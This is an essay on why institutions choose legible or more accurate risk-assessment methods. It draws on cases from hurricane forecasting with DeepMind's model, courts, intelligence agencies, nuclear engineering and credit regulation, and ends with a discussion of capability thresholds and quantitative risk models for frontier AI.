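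The British government publishes its National Risk Register as a five-by-five grid. Each risk, from a pandemic to a failure of the electricity network, appears as a "reasonable worst-case scenario". The likelihood bands are defined by percentages, from under 0.2% to over 25%, so officials have to estimate a probability before they can place a risk on the grid. The grid loses some precision, but a minister or local emergency planner can read it quickly. This is better than having a team choose "unlikely" by feel, because people can later compare the bands with what happened, at least for the more common risks.

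Of these institutions, those responsible for reactors and crewed spacecraft have gone furthest in using probability estimates instead of risk matrices. In the ISO standard *Space systems* (2019), probabilistic assessment is intended for projects that could kill or seriously injure people or destroy critical or very valuable equipment. Managers of other projects can choose their method. The expensive, less legible method is therefore expected where an accident would be worst, while a team building a cheap satellite that endangers nobody can use a risk matrix.

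## Weather forecasting, where the more accurate method was adopted

Weather forecasters usually find out within days whether a forecast was right, while a reactor engineer may never learn whether an estimate was. Weather services adopted computer simulation in the 1950s and AI in the 2020s, though few outsiders could follow how either method worked. The adoption of AI is the strongest counterexample to the idea that institutions prefer legible methods, because even the forecasters who use AI models can't explain how the models produce their predictions.

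### Computers and chances of rain

In 1950 a group that included the meteorologist Jule Charney and the mathematician John von Neumann used ENIAC, an early electronic computer, to calculate the next day's weather. Each 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to compute. Sweden began routine computer forecasts in 1954 and the United States in 1955. The first American computer forecasts were no better than the maps that experienced forecasters drew by hand, and it took several years of work to make them very useful.

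These numerical models divide the atmosphere into a grid of boxes. They start from the current temperature, pressure and wind, use the laws of physics to calculate the conditions in each box a few minutes later, and repeat the calculation until they reach the forecast day. Forecasters used the results as guidance and still wrote the forecasts themselves.

In the mid-1960s the US Weather Bureau began publishing the probability of rain across the country. People still disagree about what a 30% chance of rain means, but the forecasts' calibration is easy to check. When Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler checked it for forecasters in Chicago in the 1970s, the probabilities closely matched how often it rained.

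The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) similarly publishes the probability that a patch of bad weather will become a tropical cyclone. In *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report*, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) checked 664 of these forecasts for the Atlantic in 2025. The two-day forecasts were well calibrated overall, though when the forecast probability was 70% to 90%, storms formed slightly more often than predicted.

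### How the Hurricane Center scores itself

An average error means little unless one knows how hard the storms were to predict. Forecasters therefore compare their errors with those of a simple baseline:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

For a storm's path, the Center's baseline is a formula called CLIPER5, which uses the storm's recent movement, its position, the date and the behaviour of past storms. It contains no information about the current state of the atmosphere. A forecast with a skill of 0 is no better than the baseline, and a perfect one scores 100. In 2025 the official forecasts of where Atlantic storms would be in 48 hours were wrong by 53.4 nautical miles on average (about 99 km), and the baseline by 190.6. The skill was

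100 × (190.6 − 53.4) / 190.6 = 72%

The same formula works for probabilities, with Brier scores in place of the errors. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who always says 30% scores 0.21. A forecaster who scores 0.14 has a skill of 33%.

In 2025, the Center's official forecasts of wind speed three days ahead had larger errors than in the previous five years, but their skill relative to the baseline improved. Their average error was 15.8 knots, 45% more than the earlier average of 10.9. Many of the storms strengthened unusually fast, however, and the baseline's error rose from 19.2 knots to 31.6, so the Center's skill rose from 43% to 50%. Some people have argued that these baselines are a poor measure of difficulty. The Center replies that from 1990 to 2009 the baseline's errors explained 67% of the yearly variation in the Center's one-day track errors, though only 23% at five days.

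Outsiders can check the accuracy of hurricane forecasts. The National Hurricane Center publishes the errors of individual forecasts going back to 1970. It also reports its results against targets under a 1993 law on government performance, and in 2025 it missed two of them. Its 48-hour track error was 53.4 nautical miles against a goal of 52, and its 48-hour wind error was 13.7 knots against a goal of 10. The Center sizes the circles that form the "cone" on public hurricane maps so that two-thirds of its errors from the past five years would fall inside them. For 2026, most of the circles shrank, by up to 8%.

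### Models that learn from past weather

An AI weather model starts from the current state of the atmosphere, as a physics-based model does, but it doesn't solve the equations of atmospheric physics. Its developers train it on reanalyses, which reconstruct decades of past weather from observations and a physics-based model. The AI model learns to predict each state of the atmosphere from the one before, and the training process adjusts its weights to reduce the error. It works on grids of numbers rather than text, unlike the language models that forecast political events.

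The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs what many consider the best physics-based global model, put an AI model into operation on 25 February 2025. According to ECMWF (2025), the AI model was up to 20% better than leading physics-based models on many measures, including the paths of tropical cyclones, and used about a thousandth of the energy. In July 2025 ECMWF added an ensemble, a set of 51 slightly different forecasts that shows the range of likely outcomes. It upgraded both systems in May 2026. ECMWF also runs AI models from Google DeepMind, Huawei, Microsoft and NVIDIA every day and publishes their scores.

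The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) launched three AI-based systems on 17 December 2025. The first is an AI version of its main global model. NOAA made it by further training a Google DeepMind model (Wang, Cui and colleagues, *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*, 2025). It needs up to 99.7% less computing than the main model (ForecastWatch, *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models*, 2026). The second is an AI ensemble of 31 forecasts. The third combines that ensemble with NOAA's physics-based one, and insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reports that it consistently did better than either alone in early tests.

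Combining models reduces error because they make different mistakes. Suppose two models each have a typical error of 50 miles and neither errs consistently in one direction. If their errors are unrelated, the average of the two forecasts has a typical error of 50/√2, or about 35 miles. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, as they might for two similar models, the average has a typical error of 50 × √0.9, or about 47 miles. An AI model can therefore improve a blend even if it is no more accurate than the models already in it.

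The AI models also still need the physics-based ones. ECMWF notes that the vast majority depend on its reanalysis for training and on analyses from its physics-based system for their starting conditions.

### Two seasons with DeepMind's model

*Thinking about El Niño, Hurricane Season 2026, and AI* (Norcross, 2026) reports that Google let forecasters run DeepMind's new hurricane model on past storms before the 2025 season. Norcross had a small role in designing how Google presents the model to the public. The model did well enough that the National Hurricane Center considered its forecasts during the season, alongside those of many other models. The Center's director said 2025 would be a year for evaluating AI guidance, and the Center did not yet include it in its "consensus" forecasts, which average several models.

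The table shows the average track errors (in nautical miles) and wind errors (in knots) for Atlantic storms in 2025, from Cangialosi and colleagues' report. Every method is scored on the same forecasts, which leave out the season's first two storms because DeepMind's model wasn't available for them.

| | Track, 1 day | Track, 3 days | Track, 5 days | Wind, 1 day | Wind, 3 days | Wind, 5 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
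| Simple baseline | 88.8 | 293.5 | 428.8 | 13.7 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Main US global model (physics) | 46.0 | 128.6 | 362.3 | 12.8 | 25.8 | 32.2 |
| European global model (physics) | 37.8 | 102.7 | 174.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 35.3 |
| US regional hurricane model (physics) | 45.1 | 107.1 | 180.2 | 10.7 | 16.2 | 21.8 |
| DeepMind | 26.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 | 9.4 | 14.6 | 21.9 |
| Official forecast | 31.1 | 81.4 | 168.5 | 9.3 | 14.6 | 20.4 |

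DeepMind's three-day track error was 18% smaller than the official forecast's and about half that of the main US model. Its wind speed forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones. Its long-range track forecasts were even better in the eastern Pacific, with a five-day error of 87.3 nautical miles against 111.9 for the official forecast, but its three-day wind error there was larger than the official forecast's, at 12.9 knots against 10.5. The samples are fairly small. The five-day Atlantic figures cover 59 forecasts, many of them for the same few storms.

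The model seems to have influenced at least one important forecast. In October 2025 the Center predicted almost three days ahead that Hurricane Melissa would hit Jamaica as a Category 5 storm, the strongest category. It had never before forecast Category 5 for a storm that was still Category 1. Norcross thinks that DeepMind's consistent forecasts encouraged it to do so. *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025) credits both better physics-based regional models and the new AI ensembles, which together made forecasters more confident about predicting rapid strengthening. Nobody can know what the Center would have predicted without the AI.

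By June 2026 the National Hurricane Center routinely used DeepMind's model. The Center's *NHC Track and Intensity Models* lists it as one of six models in the main track consensus and one of eight in a similar consensus for wind speed. Both are simple averages, so when all six track models are available, a 60-mile shift in DeepMind's track forecast moves the consensus by 10 miles.

The Center has not yet published its verification of the 2026 season, but Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief there, for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific through 6 September. DeepMind's five-day track forecasts were up to 30% better than the official ones, and its wind forecasts were about as good. In October, conventional models at first forecast that Hurricane Isaias would head for southeastern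 Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly forecast a track toward the Florida Panhandle from the start. Isaias was the only Atlantic hurricane of the year, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), so the Atlantic results for 2026 are weaker evidence than those from a normal season would be.

### Where the new models fall short

Not all AI models have done as well as DeepMind's. ECMWF's AI model predicted storm paths better than its physics-based one in 2025, but Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) calls the AI model's wind forecasts "a total flop". According to Lowry, they were worse than a simple estimate from past storms. In August 2026, ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the error to a third when tested on the 2025 storms, but so far it works only for the single forecast, not the ensemble.

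The conventional European model had almost no skill at wind speed either, as the table shows. Global models, both AI and physics-based, use grids that are coarse compared with the core of a hurricane. The AI models on the Center's list have a grid spacing of about 28 km, while the regional hurricane models narrow to about 2 km around the storm. DeepMind also trained its hurricane model on a historical archive of tropical cyclones, which probably helps explain its better wind forecasts.

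Human forecasters were still better at predicting when a storm would strengthen rapidly, which the Center defines as a rise of at least 30 knots in 24 hours. The Center measures this with the critical success index, which is the number of correct forecasts of rapid strengthening divided by the number of cases that were forecast, occurred or both. If ten storms strengthen rapidly and forecasters predict eight cases, five of them correctly, there are five correct forecasts, five misses and three false alarms, so the index is 5/13, or 0.38. The index leaves out the many easy cases in which rapid strengthening was neither forecast nor observed, so a forecaster can't score well by never predicting it. The official forecasts for 2025 scored higher on this index than all the models available in real time, including DeepMind's.

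The official forecast also changes less from one update to the next. DeepMind's track forecasts for Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September 2026, were the most accurate, but at first they shifted far more between updates than the official ones. Lowry says the Center knowingly gives up some accuracy for steadiness because officials have to plan evacuations around its forecasts. Here an institution does prefer a less accurate forecast that people find easier to use, although the loss of accuracy is probably small.

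### Why forecasters accepted a model they couldn't explain

The Center used the model without waiting for a fuller explanation of how it worked, though forecasters would have liked one. In Meszaros (2026), *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, Lowry calls AI models a "black box", and the hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy says not knowing why an answer is right makes forecasters "a little uncomfortable". In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett, the Center's science officer, says that research on this is under way and that a fuller answer will probably take a few years.

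The National Hurricane Center had less need to wait before adopting DeepMind's model because it could check the model's results. It issued 240 Atlantic forecasts and 298 eastern Pacific ones in 2025, and could compare each with what the storm did at up to eight points over the following five days. Forecasters had agreed on how to score forecasts long before AI models arrived, so there was little room to dispute which model was more accurate. After one season, DeepMind's model had a record that forecasters could compare directly with those of models they had used for years.

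The model also fit easily into forecasters' work. It gives a storm's position and wind speed at set times, so its forecasts appeared as another line on maps they already used. Forecasters still decide what to tell the public, and they usually explain the uncertainty in a written discussion. Hogsett's answer to whether AI will replace them is "a resounding 'no'". People in a storm's path see the same cone and warnings as before, and don't need to know which models were used.

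The Center added DeepMind's model to its physics-based models and kept running them all, just as ECMWF runs its two systems side by side. Because the Center did not have to give up a more legible method to get a more accurate one, the case is a weaker test of the hypothesis than a straight choice between the two would have been. It still counts against the hypothesis, because the new model changed forecasts within a year even though its workings were less legible than those of the physics-based models. The 1993 law required the Center to provide figures on its errors, and the model's record was fully legible by that standard.

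The National Hurricane Center learns within five days whether a forecast was right and publishes every error, which few other institutions do. Its forecasts also don't change a hurricane's path, so it can see how each one turns out, whereas a judge who jails a defendant can't see what the defendant would have done if released.

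## What the cases share and where they differ

Legibility alone doesn't decide which methods institutions use. The National Hurricane Center let an AI model influence its forecasts within a year, although its forecasters couldn't explain how the model worked. Clinicians were slower to adopt statistical formulas that they could have calculated by hand, and most still weren't using them four decades after Meehl's book.

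The table compares the rival method in each of the six cases with what the institution already relied on. The legibility column covers working, output and record, in that order.

| Case | Accuracy gap | Legible working / output / record | Who takes the blame for an error | Whose status falls | Must anyone use it? | Adoption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formulas in psychology, against clinicians | Modest but well established; many ties | Yes / partly / yes | The clinician | Clinicians | Rarely | Seldom consulted |
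| Risk scores in courts, against judges alone | Probably favours the scores; disputed | Yes, except COMPAS / yes / partly | The judge | Judges, slightly | Many judges must see the score but can overrule it | In place and consulted; seldom changes decisions |
| Crowd forecasts in intelligence agencies, against written reports | Probably small; disputed | No / no / yes | Analysts and their managers | Senior analysts and managers | No | In place; seldom consulted |
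| Betting odds in newsrooms, against poll-based forecasts | Close to nil until the last days | No / yes / partly | Mostly the exchange | Pollsters | No, though some outlets have signed contracts | In place and consulted; effect on reporting unknown |
| Probability estimates in engineering, against matrices and checklists | Unmeasured, because accidents are rare | Only to specialists / partly / no | The agency and its managers | Managers who relied on judgement | Expected for reactors and crewed spacecraft | Changes some decisions at the nuclear regulator, fewer at NASA |
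| AI weather models, against physics-based models | Large for storm tracks; measured every season | No / yes / yes | The forecasting agency | Hardly anyone; forecasters keep the last word | No | Changes forecasts |

The columns on blame and status are the least certain because nobody measured either. Their entries are based on interviews and on who has to answer for the decision.

Only three of the rows involve the choice the hypothesis is about, between a more legible method and a less legible but probably more accurate one. The intelligence agencies hardly used the less legible method, the Hurricane Center used it almost at once, and engineers are divided. The hypothesis predicts that institutions will favour the more legible method in all three cases, so it is right about half the time.

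Weather forecasting is also the only case where the accuracy gap is both large and hard to dispute. Perhaps institutions adopt a better method when they can see that it is better. Psychology is hard to explain this way, because the evidence there was public and one-sided for decades. However, hardly any clinicians tracked the accuracy of their own predictions, and evidence about other people's errors may be easier to ignore.

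### Five explanations

The appeal of a legible method best explains the federal parole board's choice, because its grid answered critics who had demanded reasons. The Hurricane Center is the strongest evidence against this explanation, and the clinicians also fit it poorly.

Officials say they value legible methods. *Governance and Communication of Algorithmic Decision Making* (2021) describes a survey by Doove that 67 Dutch government organisations answered. Just under half used algorithms, and those organisations said they chose them for explainability, testability and accuracy. But respondents have good reason to name qualities that sound responsible, and their answers don't show how much accuracy they would give up for explainability.

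Protection from blame fits the judges best, because a mistaken release can bring them far more trouble than a needless detention. It again fits the Hurricane Center less well. The Center is also blamed for bad forecasts, but it has to publish its errors whichever method it uses, so its best way to avoid blame is to make fewer of them, although a forecaster who trusted a conventional model can give a physical reason for a mistake. Fear of blame may push an institution towards accuracy when outsiders count its errors, and otherwise towards methods that are easier to defend.

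Fear of blame seems too flexible an explanation, though, because it can account for either following a formula or ignoring it unless someone specifies beforehand which criticism is worse. A clinician can expect criticism for following a formula that fails, and a judge for ignoring a score that turns out to be right.

The status and control explanation fits the intelligence agencies best, where some officials thought the market threatened managers. Robin Hanson explains companies similarly, but a commenter on Slate Star Codex's *Why Not More Excitement About Prediction Aggregation?* objected that his view makes him look good and everyone else look bad, which is a reason to be a little wary of it. The courts are the strongest evidence against the status and control explanation, because judges in Virginia and Dane County could overrule the score. If loss of control were the main obstacle, scores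 offered on those terms should have changed many decisions, but they changed few.

Fit with the decision best explains the weather forecasting case, because DeepMind's model predicts exactly what the Center has to forecast. Crowd forecasts fitted their readers' work much less well. Anthony Aguirre of the forecasting site Metaculus told Slate Star Codex that typical decision-makers want to know what will happen, and even an 80% chance doesn't give them that certainty. He didn't think this was entirely irrational, because someone who hears "70%" on a vague question has no obvious way to tell whether that number is right.

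Better evidence for fit comes from a field unrelated to forecasting. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023) followed 30 American cities that ran 73 randomised trials of small changes to their communications, such as a reworded letter. The cities later adopted a tested change in 27% of cases. The strength of the evidence did not strongly predict which changes they adopted. The best predictor was whether the trial altered a communication the city already sent or created a new one. Organisational inertia seems to be the main reason, and it would help explain why a new line on an old map spread faster than a new forecasting platform.

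The newsroom case is the strongest evidence against this explanation, because newsrooms adopted betting odds when they needed something to show viewers and had no decision for the odds to inform.

A mandate or senior sponsor best explains the nuclear regulator's case, since its own commission made wider use of probability estimates official policy. The intelligence market also fits this explanation, because it closed after losing its sponsor. Kentucky fits worst, because the effect of its law on judges soon faded. A legislature can make judges look at a score, but it has much more trouble making them give it weight.

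No explanation fits every case, but the cases suggest that legibility matters mainly when someone with power over the institution wants the information it provides. The parole board's grid met its critics' demand for reasons, and the record of DeepMind's model met a legal demand for error figures. Clinicians and intelligence analysts faced no comparable demand, so they had little reason to switch. However, this pattern is drawn from the outcomes of these cases, so they can't also be used to test it.

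### Information as a signal

These explanations mostly assume that institutions want predictions to make decisions. Feldman and March (1981), in *Information in organizations as signal and symbol*, doubted that this was the only reason. According to the summary in Eight to Late's *The unspoken life of information in organisations* (2012), they argued that organisations collect information that has no bearing on their decisions, ignore relevant information they already have, and then request more. "They ask for reports and do not read them," Feldman and March wrote.

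Organizations gather more information than they use partly for ordinary reasons. People can absorb only so much, and the staff who gather information often aren't the ones who use it, so they have little reason to gather less. Decision-makers also know that many of their choices will look wrong later, so it is safer to ask for too much information than too little. And because people present information to support positions they already hold, readers learn to distrust it. But Feldman and March thought there was also a subtler reason. Managers are supposed to decide rationally, and gathering information shows that they are competent and have decided properly, whether or not they use it.

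An institution that wants a method for this purpose will adopt it and cite it often without changing its decisions much. Some judges used their risk scores in much this way. Later studies of health policy found similar behaviour. *Reframing knowledge translation for health policy in Kenya* reports that policymakers used research to set priorities, but also to defend decisions they had already made. In *How are mathematical models and results from mathematical models of vaccine-preventable diseases used by global health organisations*, one interviewee called estimates of vaccine impact probably the most important numbers for raising money and reporting to donors.

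A method used as a signal has to look rigorous but doesn't have to be accurate, and publishing a count of its errors could weaken the signal. Crowd forecasts may be especially poor signals, because an analyst who relies on one implies that the crowd could have done the analyst's job.

### Why public bodies drop algorithms

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) identifies 61 automated systems that governments in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States had paused or cancelled. It lists an average of about 2.4 reasons for each decision, and the table gives the most common ones.

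| Reason | Systems, out of 61 |
| --- | --- |
| Officials doubted that the system was effective | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Officials worried about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |

Doubts about whether a system works were the most common reason for cancellation, which suggests that accuracy matters more when institutions drop a method than when they choose one. Opacity isn't one of the study's ten categories of reasons, though it may have contributed to some of the protests and lawsuits. The study has no comparison group, so it can't show whether governments are more likely to cancel systems that work badly. Eighteen of the 61 cases were bans or moratoriums that came before any known use, many of them on facial recognition.

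*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) did include algorithms that survived. It covers 40 campaigns against algorithms, including some private products, and in 24 of them at least one owner abandoned the algorithm. Press coverage often sped up abandonment. Oregon had spent four years piloting a tool to predict child maltreatment, but halted it two weeks after a critical Associated Press story. Ron Wyden, one of the senators who attacked the Policy Analysis Market in 2003, had contacted Oregon officials about the tool's racial bias. Independent audits were also very effective when outsiders could get access to the algorithm. Owners found stand-alone products much easier to drop than algorithms on which other procedures depended. Lawsuits took years, and one against Idaho's system for allocating home care took 2,000 hours of lawyers' time.

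Legibility therefore makes an institution's method easier to attack as well as easier to defend. Johnson and colleagues found that some owners who announced their plans early gave up the algorithm before using it, while many hidden algorithms ran for months or years before anyone objected. An institution that cared only about keeping its method might prefer one that outsiders can't examine. The evidence comes from public sources and from campaigns the researchers selected, so it can't show how many algorithms have gone unnoticed.

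### What six cases can't settle

With six cases and five explanations, it is easy to find an explanation that fits. The cases are also a biased sample. Weather forecasting is included partly because the more accurate method was adopted, and the intelligence market partly because it is a well-known disappointment. An office that quietly compared two methods and kept the better one would leave little for researchers to study.

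Many of the explanations come from participants, such as the judges and intelligence officials researchers interviewed. If Feldman and March are right, people tend to give reasons that make their decisions sound rational, and some may not know their real reasons.

Comparing institutions that had the same method is more informative than comparing all the cases in the table. New Jersey and Kentucky shared a pretrial score, and NASA and the nuclear regulator both had fault trees. But even these pairs differ in several ways at once.

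### Is it reasonable to prefer the legible method?

An institution can have good reasons to accept a less accurate method, such as people's need to be able to appeal. When Arkansas began using an algorithm to allocate home care to people on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, many disabled people lost hours of care. According to Johnson and colleagues, nobody in the state could tell one of them why. The state dropped the algorithm three years later, after a court ruled against it. Even a very accurate method is sometimes wrong about an individual, and someone who can't see the reasons for a decision can't point out that a clerk entered the wrong fact.

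Legible methods can still be unclear to the people who need to appeal. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines the system Canada uses to sort visitor visa applications by risk. The government publishes an impact assessment of the system, a questionnaire whose answers add up to a risk level from I to IV. The assessment stresses transparency, but applicants still couldn't tell how officials would judge their case, and they swapped theories on Reddit.

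Institutions also choose legible methods because they are easier to audit. A regulator can check a public point score line by line, but can't do that with a model that has millions of weights. But Bambauer and Zarsky (2025) note in *Fair-Enough AI* that auditors can also run test cases through an opaque algorithm and look for errors or bias. They add that replacing an algorithm with a person doesn't remove the opacity.

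Legible rules are better at preventing manipulation by the people who run a method than by the people it judges. An agency that has to follow a published calculation can't as easily steer the answer the way NASA did when it assumed a booster failure rate far below the one in its data. But published rules also show people what to change to get a better score. Bambauer and Zarsky give the example of American credit scores, which reward people for having several credit cards and paying them off regularly. Better-educated people are more likely to know this, so they can score higher than others who are just as responsible. This is less of a problem for pretrial scores in court, because defendants can't change their age or past convictions.

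Legible methods may also be more stable when conditions change. Dawes's equal weights held up on new cases partly because nobody had tuned them to the old ones, and anyone can see when an item in a short formula has gone out of date. But *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) shows that a simple model can do worse if only the mix of people changes. Suppose that patients with high blood pressure have a 40% risk of some illness if they also have a heart condition and a 10% risk if they don't. A company builds a rule that looks only at blood pressure. One in five of the patients with high blood pressure in its data has a heart condition, so the rule gives everyone with high blood pressure a 16% risk. At a hospital where three in five of these patients have a heart condition, the average risk is 28%. A model that uses both facts is right in both places. If the risks themselves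 change, both models will be wrong, but the simple one is probably easier to repair.

The main argument against preferring legible methods is that they can cause avoidable errors, often for people who never find out. Blattner and colleagues tested credit models on American credit card records. In a scenario with a healthy economy, a simple five-variable model rejected about 118 of every 1,000 applicants who would have repaid, and a complex model rejected about 103. The simple model also approved about 632 of every 1,000 applicants who would default, compared with 534 for the complex one. The 15 extra applicants who were rejected but would have repaid would not know that a better model would have accepted them, so they can't complain. Low-risk defendants in jail are in a similar position.

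### When limiting institutions to simple methods costs too much

Blattner and colleagues also modeled the choice between simple and complex algorithms mathematically. In their model, a regulator oversees a lender with somewhat different aims. The regulator can't read a complex algorithm in full, but it can read a short description of the algorithm's results based on a few facts about applicants. It can either require a simple algorithm that it can read in full, or allow a complex one and limit what the description may show.

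Suppose a lender predicts repayment from whether applicants have defaulted before and whether they have a credit line secured on their home. The regulator worries about recessions, so it wants a credit line to raise the prediction by 4 percentage points less than the lender wants. The regulator can read only past default. The four types of applicant are equally common, and the numbers are predicted chances of repayment, in per cent.

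| Applicant | Lender's model | Regulator's ideal | Simple rule | Lender's model with limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No past default, no credit line | 90 | 90 | 91 | 88 |
| No past default, credit line | 96 | 92 | 91 | 94 |
| Past default, no credit line | 60 | 60 | 67 | 58 |
| Past default, credit line | 78 | 74 | 67 | 76 |
| Typical distance from the ideal | 2.8 | – | 5 | 2 |

The simple rule uses past default alone. Under the limits, the lender can keep its complex model, but its predictions must average 91% for people without a past default and 67% for people with one. The limited model gets closer to the regulator's ideal than the simple rule does. But if the regulator wanted the credit line to count for 20 points less, the simple rule would still be off by 5 points, and the limited model by 10.

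In general, the regulator should allow the complex model if

average of (unexplained disagreement)² < average of (unexplained ideal)²

The left side is the part of the difference between the lender's and the regulator's preferred predictions that the short description misses. The right side is the part of the regulator's preferred predictions that a simple model would miss. In the example, the left side is 4 and the right side is 25, but the left side is 100 with the larger disagreement. A ban on complex models therefore makes sense only if the disagreement is harder to describe than the regulator's preferred predictions are.

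The regulator can do better by asking about the credit line, the only thing it and the lender disagree about. If the regulator set the average predictions for people with and without a credit line, the lender's model would match the regulator's ideal exactly, however large the disagreement.

The credit card data gave a similar result. The complex model used 518 variables and the simple one five. The researchers identified minority applicants from names and addresses. The simulated regulator wanted these applicants treated equally, so it set limits on the five variables that best predicted minority status. The error in the table is the average squared error, as in a Brier score. The approval gap is how much more often the lender approved other applicants than minority ones.

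| Model | Error | Approval gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complex, no limits | 0.093 | 4.5 points |
| Complex, with limits | 0.103 | Close to 0 |
| Simple | 0.110 | 1.8 points |

The complex model with limits was more accurate than the simple one and fairer by this measure. But the comparison covered only one kind of loan and used a simulated regulator with precisely defined goals.

The theorem gives different answers for the earlier cases. A court probably loses little accuracy by using a simple score, so it has little to gain from allowing a complex one. In hurricane forecasting, the simple baseline is far less accurate than DeepMind's model, and the Center and the public both want an accurate forecast of the storm's position. Insisting on a method that anyone could follow would be very hard to justify. Porter's Army engineers are closer to the opposite extreme, because their opponents disputed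 how they counted nearly everything. There, a fixed public calculation may be worth some loss of accuracy.

The regulator in the model knows where its aims differ from the lender's. A regulator without that knowledge can't tell which facts to ask about, and a simple model may be the safer choice. The model also leaves out the applicant, who may want a reason as much as the regulator does. Bambauer and Zarsky describe one way to give a reason without disclosing how the algorithm works, which is to tell rejected applicants what would have to change for them to be approved.

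## How the risks of AI systems are assessed

"AI risk assessment tool" can mean an AI system that estimates some other risk, as DeepMind's hurricane model does, or a method for judging the risks that AI systems pose. The experience of courts, forecasters and weather services suggests how institutions will treat AI systems that estimate risks. Weather services adopted them quickly because the forecasts fitted the maps forecasters already used and could be checked within days. Intelligence agencies can now get good AI forecasts cheaply, but analysts gain little by citing them unless a senior official asks. Judges will probably overrule an AI system's score about as often as they overrule a checklist, and for the same reasons. Medicine may be closer to weather forecasting, since doctors can often compare a device's reading of a scan with what they find later. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential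 Opacity* (Rost, 2026) reports that American regulators had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI by early 2025, 76% of them in radiology, though these figures don't show how often doctors act on the results.

The risks of AI systems themselves are harder to judge. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier AI, have to decide whether each new model is safe enough to release. Some of the harms they worry about most, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, have almost no past cases from which to estimate a rate.

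### Tests and thresholds

A capability test gives a model a set of tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and counts how many it completes. The company decides in advance what level of skill would be dangerous, and responds if a model reaches that threshold. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that companies mainly rely on such thresholds to decide whether a risk is acceptable. At Meta, crossing a threshold can mean not releasing the model or halting its development. Anthropic and OpenAI tend to require stronger safeguards at each higher threshold. Each AI developer sets its own thresholds, whereas in aviation the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

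Risk tiers sort models or hazards into named bands, such as "moderate" or "critical". The band may come from a capability test, expert judgement or both. Tiers are easy to read, but they lose information in the same way as the risk matrices Cox criticised.

The research organisation METR, which evaluates AI models, measures capability in units of time. Its researchers give models tasks, mostly in software, and record how long skilled people need for each one. They then fit a curve to the results:

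chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and s controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If h is four hours and s is 1, the model completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. It reaches 99% only on tasks that take a person about two and a half minutes or less.

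The relevant figure depends on who is using the model. A hospital that wants to rely on it would care about the 99% figure. A criminal who can retry without penalty might accept 20%, because at least one of five independent attempts would succeed 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). The four-hour headline figure doesn't describe either situation or measure how much damage a completed task could do.

### One risk assessed in two ways

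Suppose a company worries that its next model could help criminals attack small businesses with ransomware, which locks a firm's files until the firm pays. The numbers in this example are invented. The company gives the model 50 hacking exercises and decides that any model that solves at least 60% of them needs stronger safeguards, such as filters that block requests for malicious code. The new model solves 27, or 54%, so the company releases it with its ordinary safeguards.

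With only 50 exercises, the standard error of the score is about 7 points (√(0.54 × 0.46 / 50)), so the model's true success rate could easily be above 60%. The testers may also have given it only one attempt at each exercise, whereas an attacker could make dozens. If the company had added a safety margin by acting at 50% instead of 60%, this model would have triggered the stronger safeguards. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires such a margin, but Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often leave it out.

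Even a perfectly measured 54% wouldn't tell the company how many businesses would lose money, or how much. A quantitative risk model tries to estimate that. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method, developed by Malcolm Murray and others, that resembles the event trees nuclear engineers use. The analyst chooses a typical attack, breaks it into steps, estimates how often each step succeeds without AI, uses test scores and other evidence to estimate how much AI changes each step, and combines the results. Researchers have applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. For the ransomware example it might look like this:

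| | Without the model | With the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks attempted per year | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| A fraudulent email gets the attackers in | 10% | 15% |
| The malware gets past the firm's defences | 20% | 30% |
| The firm can't restore its files from a backup | 25% | 25% |
| Successful attacks per year | 25 | 112.5 |
| Average loss per successful attack | €200,000 | €200,000 |
| Expected loss per year | €5 million | €22.5 million |

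No single step more than doubles, but together the changes multiply the expected loss by 4.5 (2 × 1.5 × 1.5). The company can also use the table to compare remedies. If better backups cut the chance in the fourth row from 25% to 10%, the expected loss with the model would fall to €9 million, even though the model would be as capable as before. The company could not have identified this remedy from the threshold test.

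The weak point is the right-hand column. An analyst might infer from the 54% score that malware will get past defences 30% of the time instead of 20%, but no established formula connects the two figures. If the model improved only the emails, the expected loss would be €7.5 million. If attempts tripled, emails worked 20% of the time and malware worked 40% of the time, it would be €60 million. An honest report would therefore put the added loss between €2.5 million and €55 million a year. Some executives would find that range less useful than "below the threshold", even though it addresses a more important question.

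Another approach, by Rodriguez and colleagues, is to measure how much AI reduces the resources an attacker needs at the bottlenecks. If an attack takes 100 hours and 80 of them go into finding a way in, a model that does everything else saves only a fifth of the time. A model could therefore do well on most of the exercises in a capability test and add little danger, or fail most of them and add a lot by helping with the bottleneck.

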